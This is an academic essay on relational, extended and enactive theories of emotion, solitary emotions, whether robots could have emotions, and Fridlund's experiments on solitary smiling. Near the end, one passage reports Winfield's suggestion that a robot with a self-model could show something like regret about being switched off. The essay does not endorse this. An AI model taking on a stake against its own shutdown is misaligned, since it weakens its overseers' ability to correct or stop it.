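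Examples like this suggest that an interaction can have a pattern that neither party intends. Enactivists build on this idea, starting from the living body. A body has to keep itself going, so some things around it are good for it and others are bad. Enactivists call the body's active dealings with these things sense-making, and they think two people can make sense of a situation jointly. De Jaegher and colleagues argue that interactive processes can complement individual mechanisms of social understanding and sometimes replace them. If Nora can find out what Paul means by answering him and seeing what he does next, she may not need to work out his intentions first.

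Their paper is about understanding, so a defender needs a further argument to apply it to emotion. Colombetti (2015) provides part of that argument in *Enactive affectivity, extended*. She argues that if cognition is sense-making, it is affective from the start, presumably because a creature that makes sense of things already finds them good or bad for itself. Joint sense-making would then be affective too.

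A parent soothing a baby is a good test of the distinction between context, enabling conditions and constituents. The baby cries, her father rocks her and sings, she quietens a little, and he lowers his voice to match. The father's family history and the noise in the street are context, because they affect the soothing but aren't necessary for it. His presence may be an enabling condition, since a very young baby has few ways to calm herself. The interaction is a constituent of the soothing, because the two of them do it together. This doesn't settle whether the interaction is also a constituent of the baby's calm, since a sceptic can accept that soothing takes two people and still say that the calm belongs only to the baby.

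Enactivist accounts of social understanding also have critics. Schönherr (2016) rejects De Jaegher's constitutive claim and argues that enactivists have no plausible alternative to the traditional view that people in an interaction attribute beliefs and desires to each other. Herschbach offers a mechanistic explanation instead. If the constitutive claim is doubtful for social understanding, it can give little support to the same claim about emotion.

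### Diaries, saxophones and the extended view

Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that some mental states extend beyond the body. In their example, Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has mild Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries, consults easily and trusts without question. Clark and Chalmers think that the notebook is part of the physical basis of Otto's belief. They rely on a parity principle, under which something outside the head counts as part of a mental process if it does what we would readily count as part of one were it done inside the head.

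Colombetti and Roberts (2014), in *Extending the extended mind*, argue that anyone who accepts the extended mind argument about belief should accept it about emotion. They don't defend the original argument, so their conclusion is conditional. They first consider dispositions. In their example, Eve keeps a diary of what her parents do to annoy her, and she resents them again whenever she rereads it. Without the diary, she might well forget these complaints and think of her parents more kindly. If she had rehearsed the same complaints in her head, nobody would hesitate to call her resentful, so by the parity principle the diary is part of what realises her standing resentment.

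Colombetti and Roberts consider the objection that Eve's diary only stores beliefs about her parents, and that the resentment these beliefs produce is still inside her. They reply that she could have filled the diary with evocative pictures, which don't assert anything. Another of their characters calms himself with a stress ball, which stores no information.

Episodes of emotion need a different argument, because they unfold over time. Clark accepts that two things can influence each other without forming one mental process, and suggests looking for a self-stimulating loop. His model is a turbocharged engine, whose exhaust drives a turbine that forces more air into the engine and increases its power. The engine produces the exhaust, but the exhaust is also part of how the engine makes its power. Clark also thinks it matters whether someone designed or maintained the loop for that purpose.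 If rain on a window happens to help a person think, he treats it as background. He is more inclined to count the rain as part of the process if someone designed a robot to time its problem-solving by the drops.

Colombetti and Roberts apply this to a jazz saxophonist whose best friend has died. She plays a phrase, and its tone and pace affect her sadness, which affects what she plays next. Because she is improvising, she can't plan the music, and she doesn't know quite how her grief will develop either. The saxophone lets her reach a feeling that unfolds in a particular way, which she couldn't have reached without it.

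They consider the components of emotion separately. The saxophone fairly obviously extends her expression. Writing in a diary may extend appraisal, since people often find out what they think of an event by writing about it. It is harder to show that feeling can be extended. Clark himself thinks that only the brain can combine information quickly enough to produce consciousness, but Roberts, in *Extending Emotional Consciousness*, argues that the physical basis of some emotional experience includes things outside the body.

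Colombetti and Roberts also offer a much weaker claim as a fallback. The saxophonist's feeling at any given moment may depend only on her brain, but a full account of how it develops has to mention the saxophone. That is probably true, but the saxophone can help explain the feeling without being part of it, just as hills help explain a river's course without being part of the river.

### The coupling-constitution objection

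Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa think arguments like these commit a fallacy. Something outside a person can steadily affect her mental process, and even be affected by it in turn, without being part of it. Griffiths and Scarantino raise the same worry about emotion.

A heating system illustrates their point, though the example isn't theirs. A boiler warms a house until the thermostat switches the boiler off, and when the house cools, the thermostat switches it on again. The two devices strongly and continually influence each other, but the gas burns only in the boiler.

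Krueger and Szanto reply that no one claims that just any causal link is enough. If Inga comes home and lights candles, they soothe her, but her calm doesn't affect the candles. The saxophone passes a stricter test, which Krueger and Szanto take from the philosopher Robert Wilson. The player and the instrument are reliably causally connected, they influence each other and work as a single system, and together they do something that neither could do alone.

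But the boiler and thermostat also pass this test, because together they keep the house at 20 degrees, which neither could do alone. We can reasonably say that both are parts of the process that regulates the temperature, and that only the boiler is burning anything. So the test can identify a larger system without showing that every process in the system happens throughout it. The saxophone is clearly part of the process by which the player expresses and manages her grief. Whether it is part of the grief depends on whether grief includes that process or is a feeling that the process only affects.

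Krueger and Szanto resist this division because they think that experience, expression and regulation support one another so closely that there may be no separate inner feeling for the music to act on. But close mutual support is still a causal relation, so Adams and Aizawa could repeat their objection. They would have to give it up only if expression were part of an emotion, as Scherer's list of components implies.

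Clark's suggestion about purpose doesn't help much here. A professional has kept up her musical habits for years, whereas a beginner may pick up a borrowed saxophone one evening and become absorbed in playing it. If playing affected both in the same way, it would be odd for the instrument to be part of the professional's grief but not the beginner's.

Critics of the extended view also want a scientific criterion for what counts as an emotion. Krueger and Szanto answer that defining emotion as a bodily feeling would beg the question, and that emotions may not form a natural class anyway, in which case no natural facts settle the boundary. This protects the extended view from refutation but also limits what it can claim. If no facts settle the boundary, philosophers who count the saxophone as part of grief have chosen a way of using the word and haven't discovered anything about grief.

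I find Griffiths and Scarantino's view that the dispute is largely semantic fairly convincing for cases like Eve's. Both sides expect her resentment to fade if she loses the diary, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against either. In *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, Colombetti and Krueger use more modest terms, describing objects and other people as supports for someone's affective states, which doesn't require them to be parts of those states.

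### Whose emotion a shared emotion is

The phenomenologist Max Scheler described a father and mother standing beside the body of their child. Krueger and Szanto use his example to show how an emotion might extend across two people. Each parent feels the other's hand and hears the other sobbing, which changes their own grief. They grieve for the same child, for the same reasons and with many of the same memories. According to Krueger and Szanto, the parents experience the grief as one they share rather than as two separate griefs.

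"Sharing" is ambiguous, however. Two neighbours can share a taste in cars, each owning the same model, or they can share one car. Bohl (2016), in *No Joint Ownership! Shared Emotions Are Social-relational Emotions*, points out that nobody doubts people can share emotions in the first sense. The controversial claim is that a single episode of grief belongs to both parents.

Krueger (2013), in *Merleau-Ponty on shared emotions and the joint ownership thesis*, argues that the joy between a baby and an adult can be one experience with two subjects. Very young babies can't do much to direct their own attention, so Krueger argues that a baby needs a cheerful adult to hold her attention long enough for a positive emotion to arise. The baby and the adult also affect the timing of each other's actions. During breastfeeding, for example, the mother jiggles the baby to get her to start sucking again,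 and the baby waits for the jiggling to stop. Following Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Krueger adds that the baby does not yet firmly distinguish herself from the adult.

Bohl thinks this description of the baby counts against the conclusion. The mother does distinguish herself from her baby. If the baby doesn't, their experiences have different structures and can't be one experience. Krueger might say that a single emotion can be experienced in two ways, but Bohl replies that an episode of emotion isn't a separate object that people then experience. (The reply won't move someone who accepts unfelt emotions. Krueger and Szanto mention a person who realises only the next day that he was angry with his boss in a meeting.)

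Her other objection seems decisive to me. Even if two people jointly produce an emotion, it doesn't follow that they jointly own it. For example, a patient and a dialysis machine clean the patient's blood together, but the clean blood belongs only to the patient. Bohl proposes that shared emotions are a special kind of individual emotion, which typically arises within close communal relationships or helps to create them.

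Krueger's later position is more cautious. He now says that the adult's emotion is literally part of the baby's experience but that the baby's emotion is not part of the adult's, because adults can control their own attention. So even in his best case, where two people are very closely connected, both take part in the exchange but only the baby shares in the other's emotion, and this difference depends on what each can do individually. Krueger also doubts that adults can form a collective emotion of this kind, even in a crowd captivated by a charismatic speaker.

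### What a robot would need to take part

A robot might hum along while an old man sings his late wife's favourite song. It might slow down when his voice breaks, and he might start again when he hears it waiting. The theories differ more in what they require of the robot than in whose emotion they would consider this to be.

| View | What the robot would need in order to take part | Whose emotion it would be |
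|---|---|---|
| Constructionist | A place in a practice that shapes people's emotions | The man's |
| Situated | Responses to his signals that affect how the episode develops | The man's |
| Enactive | A life of its own to maintain, if it is to be a full partner in making sense of things | Joint, if at all, and only with a full partner |
| Extended | Steady two-way influence that lets him feel or express something he otherwise could not | The man's |
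| Joint ownership | An experience to share with him | Both of theirs |

The constructionist requirement is easy to meet. Griffiths and Scarantino mention prayer beads and Prozac among the technologies people use to manage their emotions, and neither responds to anyone. To have an emotion in Averill's sense, however, a robot would have to appraise situations for itself, and people would have to hold it to the rules of the role, for instance by expecting it to calm down after an apology.

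On the situated view, a robot could in principle sulk. It would need something to gain from its user and a way to withhold cooperation until it got it, and the mechanism might be quite simple. But the old man's sadness can develop in response to the robot's humming even if the robot has nothing at stake.

The extended view rules out more robots. The machine with the fixed display, which stayed equally friendly whatever Anna did, would be like Inga's candles, a cause of her emotion and not part of it. The humming robot does better because he changes what it does and it changes what he does. If the saxophone is part of the musician's grief, then the robot can be part of the old man's, and nobody supposes that the saxophone is sad. (The same reasoning could work in the other direction. If a robot had emotions of its own, a person might be part of one of them.)

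Enactivism is the most demanding of these theories. Present-day robots don't have to keep themselves alive, so on a strict reading nothing matters to them and they can't make sense of anything, alone or with someone else. But Colombetti allows the processes underlying a living creature's affective states to include non-organic parts, and suggests that moods may extend in this way. So a robot that couldn't make sense of things with the old man might still be part of his mood.

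However, a robot with no emotions of its own could not do for a baby what Krueger thinks a parent does. In his account, the adult's own emotion becomes part of the baby's experience. Such a robot might hold the baby's attention and cheer her up by smiling and singing at the right moments, but it would have no emotion for her to share.

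## The objection that people have emotions when alone

DeLancey's main objection to Dumouchel and Damiano is that people have emotions when they are alone. In his 2018 review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he points out that even far from other people he could feel terror at a flood, delight at a shiny rock on the beach, sadness on learning that a favourite tree had fallen, or anger at a cow for trampling his flowers. He thinks the problem is obvious and complains that *Living with Robots* never discusses it.

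Some of these cases are cleaner than others. People often learn that a tree has fallen because somebody tells them. The cow can look back at him, and Dumouchel and Damiano, who compare life with robots to life with pets, could hardly deny that a person can have some kind of exchange with a cow. The flood and the rock suit DeLancey better because neither responds to anyone's expression. Using the flood, the argument goes like this:

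1. A person can be terrified by a flood when no other agent is present.
2. If every emotion were wholly a relation between two or more interacting agents, nobody could have one when no other agent was present.
3. So it is false that every emotion is wholly a relation between two or more interacting agents.

The word "interacting" matters because many relations still hold when a person is alone. John is still taller than Louise when he is alone in a forest. If being sad were like being taller, as Damiano and Dumouchel suggest, he could be sad there too. But they also say that an emotion is a moment in a process of coordination between at least two agents, which would mean that John could not be sad when no such process is happening.

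DeLancey's other argument uses coordination as evidence against the theory. Suppose an observer can see two men, Tom and Steve, who are alone in different places and can't see anyone. Tom is angry and Steve is happy. To use an example that isn't DeLancey's, if she needs to borrow a ladder, she will ask Steve. She chooses between the men by the emotions they already have, before she has interacted with either of them. If emotions were solely relations between agents, neither man could have the emotion she sees. DeLancey concludes that people can use emotions to coordinate because an emotion consists primarily of one organism's internal states.

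Dumouchel could again reply that Tom's state isn't a definite emotion until someone responds to it. But the state already belongs to Tom, differs from Steve's and explains why she avoids him, so it has most of the features that people expect anger to have.

### How much the argument refutes

DeLancey's target is the claim that emotions are wholly social and wholly relational. Weaker claims about interaction fare much better.

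| Claim | Does terror at a flood refute it? |
|---|---|
| Every emotion is wholly an exchange between agents | Yes |
| Every emotion has a present exchange as an essential part | Yes |
| Some episodes of emotion have an exchange as a part | No |
| People need exchanges with others in order to develop emotions | No |
| Exchanges often cause or shape emotions | No |

A thing can have parts that other things of its kind lack. For example, a basket can be part of one bicycle even though other bicycles don't have one. Similarly, the exchange of sneers and shouts might be part of a husband's anger in a quarrel, even though he could also be angry at a jammed door while alone at home.

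DeLancey seems to allow for this. He accepts that some of the mechanisms behind an emotion may have developed through interaction, and that in some situations they may operate in an irreducibly social way. He insists only that emotions also require particular kinds of brain events.

That requirement doesn't follow from the solitary cases alone. The terrified man is alone, but he is facing a flood, and someone could hold that his terror is a relation between him and the water. Similarly, defenders of the extended view would say that the grieving saxophonist's grief includes her saxophone even when she is alone. DeLancey therefore needs a further argument, so he compares emotion with mental rotation, the ability to imagine an object turning. A good explanation of mental rotation has to mention the world, because people use it to control their movements among solid objects, but it also has to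 mention the representations that they manipulate in their heads. DeLancey thinks that emotions likewise can't be explained well without rich events inside the organism. This is plausible for terror, but it depends on which explanations turn out to be best, so it is less secure than the point that people have emotions when alone.

### Redefining emotion

Damiano and Dumouchel already accept that their definition excludes some of what people ordinarily call emotions, so they could say that it excludes terror at a flood.

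The revised definition makes the theory consistent, but it has awkward results. Suppose a woman is alone on her roof in a rising flood, her heart pounding as she looks for something that floats. Then a neighbour rows into view and shouts to her. Under this definition, she had no emotion until he appeared, although her heart rate and her judgement of the danger have hardly changed.

Scientists sometimes improve a category by removing things from it, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because whales have more in common with other mammals. To justify removing solitary terror from the emotions, Damiano and Dumouchel would have to show that it works differently from terror in company, which is partly a matter for experiment. If the two work in the same way, one theory will explain both, and it won't be a theory about exchanges. Redefinition also does little to settle the question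 about robots, because we could call the woman's state on the roof something other than an emotion and still ask whether a robot could have it.

Nogueira de Carvalho (2022), in *How Shallow is Fear?*, tries to show that the disagreement is about more than a definition. He complains that writers on fear concentrate on people who meet dangerous animals alone in the woods, when most fear occurs among other people. A frightened child looks for her caretaker, calls her and holds out her arms, and the caretaker picks her up and reassures her. Following the philosopher John Dewey, he holds that the child's fear is this whole way of behaving, together with her feelings. An opponent could accept this description of events but use the word "fear" only for the inner part. Nogueira de Carvalho answers that his account has different consequences. It allows that animals without language or self-awareness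 can be afraid, and it gives neuroscientists a reason to study the brain circuits involved in social learning.

Nogueira de Carvalho may well be right that people are usually afraid around other people. But DeLancey needs only one solitary case, so it doesn't help that such cases are uncommon. Nogueira de Carvalho can account for the woman on the roof if her fear requires only the capacity to coordinate it with others. Some of what he writes suggests this, but a capacity is something she has by herself.

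### Relations to people who are absent

Dumouchel considered solitary emotions long before DeLancey raised them, in his 1995 book *Emotions*, which Mark Anspach reviewed in *COV&R-Bulletin No. 11 (Oct. 1996)*. According to Anspach, Dumouchel allows that a broken Coke machine or a sunny day can set off an emotion. The emotion is still social because the person expresses it in a way that others are sensitive to, and because its meaning depends on the person's past and present relations with other people. Whether an intense feeling is fear or remorse depends on the person's circumstances, not on the sensation. Dumouchel ends the book by applying the theory to the pleasure of listening to music alone in one's room.

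Remorse is a good case for him. A man who lies awake with a churning stomach after a row with his brother may be afraid of what his brother will do or sorry for what he did, and he can't tell which from the churning. But which emotion he feels seems to depend on what he believes about his relations with his brother, and this belief may be false. Someone who wrongly thinks he has run over a neighbour's dog can feel remorse without having harmed anybody.

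An individualist can easily explain why imagined company would affect people's emotions, because beliefs about absent people are in the believer's head. According to Brown's *Passionate Engines*, a review of DeLancey's 2002 book of the same name, DeLancey thinks that a person who fears something absent or imagined must be representing it. If a person can fear an imagined snake, he can presumably also be embarrassed in front of an imagined audience. So even if imagined company turns out to affect people's emotions a great deal, this won't by itself favour the relational theory.

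The point about expression has a similar weakness. When nobody is around, "a way to which others are sensitive" can only mean that others would respond if they were there. Sugar in a sealed jar is soluble even though it isn't touching water, and its solubility is a fact about the sugar. In the same way, Dumouchel would be describing something the lone man has on his own.

Solitude is also a problem for Dumouchel's idea that another person's response settles what an emotion is. If a man drowns before anyone reaches him, nobody ever responds. The idea then implies that whether he was afraid is never settled, which would be a very strange conclusion.

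### Emotions that come from earlier exchanges

A defender might say instead that solitary emotions derive from past exchanges. Like Griffiths and Scarantino, Hufendiek in *Embodied Emotions* examines social support for the development of emotions as well as for single episodes. On this view, a man alone in a flood owes his terror partly to the people who picked him up when he cried as a baby. Dumouchel's 1995 book makes a more radical claim. According to Anspach, it presents affective coordination as a process that exists before the agents it coordinates and makes them into autonomous individuals.

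People who reply this way normally give up the claim that interaction is part of an emotion and treat it as an enabling condition instead. Nogueira de Carvalho cites a study by Frans de Waal and Denise Johanowicz in which young rhesus monkeys spent time with stump-tailed macaques, a more tolerant species, and began to make up after fights more often. They kept doing so after they returned to their own group. Nogueira de Carvalho regards making up as part of the loser's fear. If that is right, the young monkeys' fear unfolded differently because of companions who were no longer there. But the monkeys learned what to do about a rival, and the study gives no reason to think that they learned to be afraid of him.

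A defender could avoid this retreat by saying that an emotion's history helps make it the emotion it is. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, even though a lamp could cause an otherwise identical burn. Perhaps terror is terror only if it developed out of exchanges with other people. But then two men could run from the same flood with the same thoughts, feelings and bodily changes, and only one of them would be terrified. The proposal also implies that a creature that grew up without any company would have no emotions, which evidence could show to be false.

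### Limiting the claim to social emotions

The relational theorist could concede that terror does not depend on interaction and limit the theory to emotions such as shame, envy and affection. This fits Griffiths's view that emotions are not all one kind of thing.

This would be a large concession for Dumouchel, however. Anspach stresses that the 1995 theory covers all emotions, not just those that are clearly about other people, like envy. Thirty years later, Dumouchel still told Huby and Ervas that emotions are "not solitary or private experiences". Limiting the claim to emotions like shame is not enough either, because people can be ashamed while alone. The theorist has to restrict it further, to particular episodes such as a quarrel or a parent's play with a baby.

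The restriction matters less for companion robots. People are more likely to feel fondness or amusement with Paro than terror, and an exchange might be part of those emotions even if it is never part of terror. Limiting the claim therefore gives up a general theory of emotion, but it keeps most of what interested Dumouchel and Damiano about social robots and still allows that a person alone in a flood is afraid.

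### From a person alone to a robot alone

DeLancey uses solitary emotions only to criticise the relational theory. Baron also considers whether robots could have them, in his 2019 Philosophy Now review, *Living with Robots by Paul Dumouchel & Luisa Damiano*. He observes that Paro does nothing when nobody is with it. Its apparent enjoyment of life exists only in relation to the people who play with it, and to that extent it fits the relational theory. But humans have emotions when alone, and Baron says this is true even of those who grew up without social contact. He adds that robots much more complex than Paro might also have emotions when alone.

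Baron is right if by "might" he only means that being alone doesn't rule out a robot having emotions. If emotions existed only between agents, a robot by itself could not have one, however its engineers built it. DeLancey's argument removes that obstacle, but it doesn't show that any robot has what an emotion requires.

DeLancey is not hopeful about the robots he expects companies to sell. He predicts that they will smile and constantly praise their owners, but feel nothing and have less internal purpose than a flea.

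People who are alone still have living bodies, memories, desires and conscious experience, and theorists disagree about which of these an emotion needs. Dumouchel's comments on the robot Paro suggest one candidate, which is having interests of one's own. He told Huby and Ervas that Paro "has no world", meaning that it has no interests apart from its programmed interactions. A dog watches a passing fly or runs after a stick, whereas Paro relates only to the person holding it. To improve social robots' relationships with humans, Dumouchel recommends giving them objectives of their own, so that they and people can work on something together. But such a robot would also have something that could go well or badly after everybody had left.

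Suppose someone switches on such a robot in an empty room, sets it to map the walls, and then leaves. Its battery is low, and the charging dock it expects by the door isn't there.

### Appraisal and function

Hamilton's reasons for crediting Kismet and Leonardo with emotions could apply to this robot too. When it finds no dock, it might evaluate the situation as bad, stop mapping, slow its motors to save power and search along the wall, even if nobody else is there.

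Without further conditions, this standard is too easy to meet. Some robot vacuum cleaners stop cleaning and return to their docks when their batteries run low, and few people would call that anxiety. Hamilton's account also requires that an evaluation set off changes throughout the robot's body that prepare it for an appropriate action, and that each emotion have its own pattern of changes. He also adopts the psychologist Nico Frijda's idea that actions motivated by emotion take priority over whatever else the agent was doing. The vacuum cleaner arguably meets Frijda's condition, but it doesn't have distinct bodily patterns for fear, anger and joy.

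Hamilton also wants people to be able to recognise the robot's expressions. This makes sense for a companion, whose expressions are meant to influence people, but it is hard to see why a robot alone in a room should need recognisable expressions. If an octopus is afraid, its fear doesn't depend on whether anyone can recognise it.

### Affect programs

DeLancey's own theory concerns what he calls basic emotions, such as fear and anger. Graham's *Passionate Engines*, another review of DeLancey's 2002 book, describes a basic emotion as a process with three stages. It starts with a natural trigger, such as a snake. The brain then represents the snake and regulates the response, using signals from the body and its own maps of the body. The process ends in characteristic behaviour, such as flight. DeLancey counts this behaviour as part of the emotion, although a person can be angry without showing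 it if some mechanism suppresses the behaviour.

He also argues that going through all these stages is enough to have the emotion. He finds it grossly implausible that a being could go through every stage of anger yet be loving and affectionate instead of angry. By the same reasoning, a robot that really went through every stage of fear would be afraid, whether or not it was alone. In the empty room, the missing dock seems a poor trigger for a basic emotion. A sudden lurch of the floor would be better, provided the robot represented the lurch as an animal does, prepared its body for danger, and drew back.

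It is much harder to say whether a robot could go through the middle stage. According to Graham, this stage includes brain chemistry as well as representations. DeLancey concludes that the computational theory of mind, which treats mental processes as computations, does not apply to basic emotions, so a robot that merely calculated a value for "fear" would presumably not qualify. Yet DeLancey also concludes that robotics is important to the future of artificial intelligence research, so he evidently thinks having a body matters. If a basic emotion also had to have an evolutionary history, then by definition no robot could have one, however similar its states were in other respects.

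The book does not treat conscious feeling as essential to emotion. DeLancey gives consciousness a role in the middle stage of some emotions, but he means an inner workspace that helps to produce behaviour and need not involve any feeling. This is hard to reconcile with his 2018 review, where he says that smiling commercial robots will lack emotions because they are neither persons nor even sentient. Perhaps he changed his mind, or meant something broader than feeling by "sentient". On the book's theory, a more relevant reason would be that such robots fake the behaviour of an emotion without going through its earlier stages.

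### A living body

Other theorists think that a robot would need a body much more like ours to have emotions. Hamilton discusses Michael Arbib, who doubts that robots will ever have the "heat" of emotion, because robots did not evolve biologically. Feeding, fighting, fleeing and reproducing motivate living things, while engineers give robots drives that suit their tasks. Rosemarie Velik holds that a robot will lack emotions unless it has a visceral system like a human's, and that detecting a change in its own body does not count as feeling it.

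Hamilton replies that there is no reason in principle to think that only biological materials can do what emotions do. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that flesh matters for its own sake. It is less effective against enactivists, who think that things matter to a creature because its body has to keep itself going. If the robot in the empty room runs out of power, it stops, but someone can charge it next week and it will carry on. A person whose heart stops for half an hour is usually dead. Her body has to keep its temperature, oxygen and blood sugar within limits all the time. (Tardigrades, tiny animals that can dry out for years and then revive, make the contrast less tidy.)

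On this view, the robot's low battery is a problem only for its owner. The robot has no emotion in the empty room, and it wouldn't acquire one if somebody walked in and stroked it. To give a robot emotions, an engineer would have to build a machine that made and repaired itself, and that would fall apart permanently if it failed to do so.

### Consciousness

A body may not be enough for emotion, or even necessary. Graham imagines a man with no sensory experience and no representation of his own body. When this man is angry, he doesn't feel his fist clench, but he does feel an intense, harsh judgement about someone he thinks is an idiot. Graham finds it perfectly sensible to call him angry. If Graham is right, a conscious robot could be angry in the empty room without any sense of its body. But someone who thinks that every emotion is a conscious experience would deny that a robot without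 consciousness has emotions, however well it regulates its body. Tappolet (2025), in *Foundations of Emotion*, describes emotions as "typically felt experiences", which allows for unfelt emotions.

Ralph Adolphs, whom Hamilton discusses, argues that behaviour can't take the place of feeling. A woman may cry because her pet has died or because winning the lottery has overwhelmed her, and Adolphs thinks we need to refer to her feelings to say which emotion she has. Hamilton answers that an observer can consider her expression and bodily changes along with her behaviour. The observer may then be able to identify her emotion, but this doesn't explain what makes it that emotion, and the robot in the empty room has no observer. An appraisal theorist has the better answer that the emotions differ because she evaluates one event as a loss and the other as a gain. Adolphs concedes that a robot without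 feelings could have emotions in a narrow sense, though he expects it to be limited and liable to break down.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux sets a higher standard. He thinks a creature is afraid only if it consciously represents itself as being in danger and applies the concept of fear to its experience. Nogueira de Carvalho explains that LeDoux distinguishes fear from the activity of defence circuits, which detect threats and produce responses such as freezing and fleeing. When researchers repeatedly exposed fruit flies to overhead shadows, the flies sped up and occasionally froze. The study was reported under a headline that flies have feelings, but LeDoux thinks it showed only that they have defence circuits. He points to evidence that such circuits can produce responses in people without their awareness. In addition, patients with damage to the amygdala, a brain structure that controls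 defensive responses, can still feel fear.

By this standard, neither the flies nor a robot that stops mapping and searches for its dock is afraid. But LeDoux thinks only humans meet it, so anyone who uses it to deny that robots have emotions must also deny that dogs do.

A robot could at least represent itself as being in danger. In the Robohub article, Winfield suggests that the way to build a robot with feelings is to give it a simulation of itself, with which it could predict what will happen to it. He thinks such a robot could show something like regret about being switched off. With a self-model, the robot in the empty room could predict that it will stop working in ten minutes and label this prediction "fear". That would supply the content that LeDoux asks for, but the robot would also have to be conscious of it. Representing itself is not enough, since a satnav represents where its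 own car is and nobody supposes that it has feelings.

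## Experiments that compare people alone and in company

People make faces even when nobody is there to see them. Many psychologists have treated these solitary faces as the purest expressions of emotion, because someone who is alone has nobody to impress or deceive. Fridlund thinks that people who are alone often have other people in mind. A woman may smile before she walks into the office because she is already imagining greeting her colleagues, and a father may scowl when he remembers telling off his son. The colleagues and the son are an implicit audience, meaning absent people whom someone imagines, or believes to be sharing the situation. Fridlund also includes the pets, houseplants and errant golf balls that people talk to.

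### Watching a film with an absent friend

Fridlund, in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, tested this idea in 1991. He showed 64 undergraduates, half of them women, a 13-minute tape of babies, a dog playing with a flower, sea otters and a comedy sketch. Sixteen students came and watched alone. The other 48 each brought a friend of the same sex, and a coin toss decided which of the two Fridlund would measure. Sixteen watched with the friend beside them. Another sixteen watched alone, believing that the friend was down the hall taking psychological tests. The last sixteen also watched alone, but believed that the friend was watching the same tape in another room. In fact, the friends in both of these groups could follow the experiment from the control room.

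Electrodes on each cheek recorded the electrical activity of the zygomatic major, the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth in a smile. Fridlund placed another electrode on the brow to check that any differences came from smiling and not from general facial tension. He told the students that he was recording brain waves and other unconscious responses. When he later asked them to guess the purpose of the study, five mentioned smiling, laughing or movement, and nobody guessed that it was about company. The students also rated how happy they had felt during the tape, from 0 to 100.

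Fridlund analysed the logarithms of the muscle readings. The table converts his group averages back into approximate microvolts.

| Condition | Left cheek | Right cheek | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came and watched alone | 15 | 20 | 58.1 |
| Alone, friend believed to be taking tests | 18 | 20 | 60.8 |
| Alone, friend believed to be watching | 27 | 26 | 53.6 |
| Friend present | 27 | 27 | 65.4 |

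Students who thought a friend was watching elsewhere smiled as much as students sitting next to a friend. They smiled much more than students who had come alone, although both groups were alone in the room. The brow readings did not follow this pattern. Reported happiness did not differ significantly between the four groups, and was lowest among the students who thought a friend was watching elsewhere.

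Fridlund says that students smiled more the more social the situation was, and the overall trend was significant. But the students whose friends were supposedly taking tests did not differ significantly from those who had come alone or from those whose friends were supposedly watching the tape, and Fridlund is cautious about both comparisons. So the experiment doesn't show whether students smiled more because they thought a friend was watching too or just because they had a friend in the building.

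In *Audience effects on solitary faces during imagery*, Fridlund, Sabini and colleagues (1990) had already found a similar result with imaginary company. They asked people to imagine enjoying themselves, either alone or with others, and recorded more activity in the smiling muscles when the scene included other people. According to Fridlund, the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for how happy people said they were. In 1992 he and two other colleagues published a replication that also covered unpleasant scenes.

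### Why the results cut both ways

These results undermine a common argument for treating emotion as private. If a solitary smile simply showed an inner state, believing that a friend was watching the same film should have had little effect on how much a student smiled, unless it also made the student happier. Fridlund concludes that people make faces in private for the same reasons as in public. This fits Damiano and Dumouchel's view that expression comes before emotion.

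The happiness ratings, however, count against Damiano and Dumouchel's theory, which is about emotions. The students who came alone reported about as much happiness as the others. If happiness consisted in an exchange with someone else, the students who came alone should have felt less of it, or none.

A defender of the theory could reply that even these students had an audience. They did smile a little, and Fridlund suggests that they may have been thinking of a friend who had stayed at home, or of people the film reminded them of. He also doubts that anyone left alone in a psychology laboratory feels sure that nobody is watching. On this interpretation, every group in the experiment had some company, and the experiment compared different amounts of it.

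One way to reduce this problem is to film people secretly. *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* (Phaf and Rotteveel, 2023) describes an experiment in which people smelled pleasant, neutral and unpleasant odours. People who knew they were being watched made easily recognisable faces. Those filmed secretly made fewer, but the two groups rated the strong odours similarly. A person sniffing a bottle could still be imagining company, and Fridlund admits that no experimenter can rule that out completely. He answers that his theory is still testable, because it predicts that people will smile more as researchers make a situation more social.

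That answer works for smiling but not for happiness, which did not clearly increase with company. If a relational theorist says that every solitary emotion has an imagined audience, even when the person is thinking only about the rising water, no observation could count against the claim.

An implicit audience is also a poor substitute for affective coordination, because the student got no response from the friend who was supposedly watching down the hall. The student's own belief about the friend made the difference.

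### How much the happiness ratings can show

Fridlund's experiment was too small to show that the four groups were equally happy. His test statistic implies that the happiness ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points within each group, so two groups of sixteen would have had to differ by about 17 points to be significantly different.

Fridlund had also described the experiment to 24 other undergraduates and asked them to predict the results. On average, they expected people watching with a friend to rate their happiness 13 points higher than people who came alone. The experiment would probably have failed to detect a difference that large. He observed a difference of 7 points in the same direction, so watching with a friend may well make people somewhat happier.

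Students who believed that a friend was watching elsewhere smiled much more than those who came alone, but rated themselves about 4 points less happy, so it is unlikely that they smiled more because they were happier. The undergraduates and five graduate students who specialised in emotion and the face had expected smiling and happiness to rise together, and both groups underestimated the effect of the absent friend.

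*Smiling in Pain* (Kunz, Prkachin and Lautenbacher, 2013) provides better evidence that company can change people's facial expressions without much changing the feelings they report. The researchers applied painful and harmless heat to the lower legs of both members of 50 couples. They tested each person alone, facing their partner and facing the experimenter, so they could compare the same person's responses in each situation. Participants smiled more with their partner than when alone, and less with the experimenter. They rated the painful heat much the same in all three situations, but rated the harmless heat slightly higher with their partner. Pain is a feeling, though it is not usually classed as an emotion.

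Even in a large experiment, the conclusions would depend on what the ratings mean. Fridlund's students gave a single happiness rating for the whole tape, after it had finished. He avoided asking them to rate each part because he thought it would make them watch themselves and behave less spontaneously. Some of them may have found the tape funny without feeling any happier. To check this, Fridlund showed the tape to twelve other people and asked them about both amusement and happiness. Those who were more amused also tended to say they were happier.

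A harder problem is that people may use the scale differently when alone and in company. A student watching alone might rate the tape 60 because it was fun by the standards of a laboratory session, while a student watching with a friend might rate it 60 because it was fairly dull compared with other time they spend together. No statistical test could reveal that the same number stood for different feelings.

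People may also report what they think they ought to feel, but that seems less of a concern here. Most people expect to be happier with friends, so if the students had reported what they thought was normal, their ratings should have risen steadily with company, but they did not.

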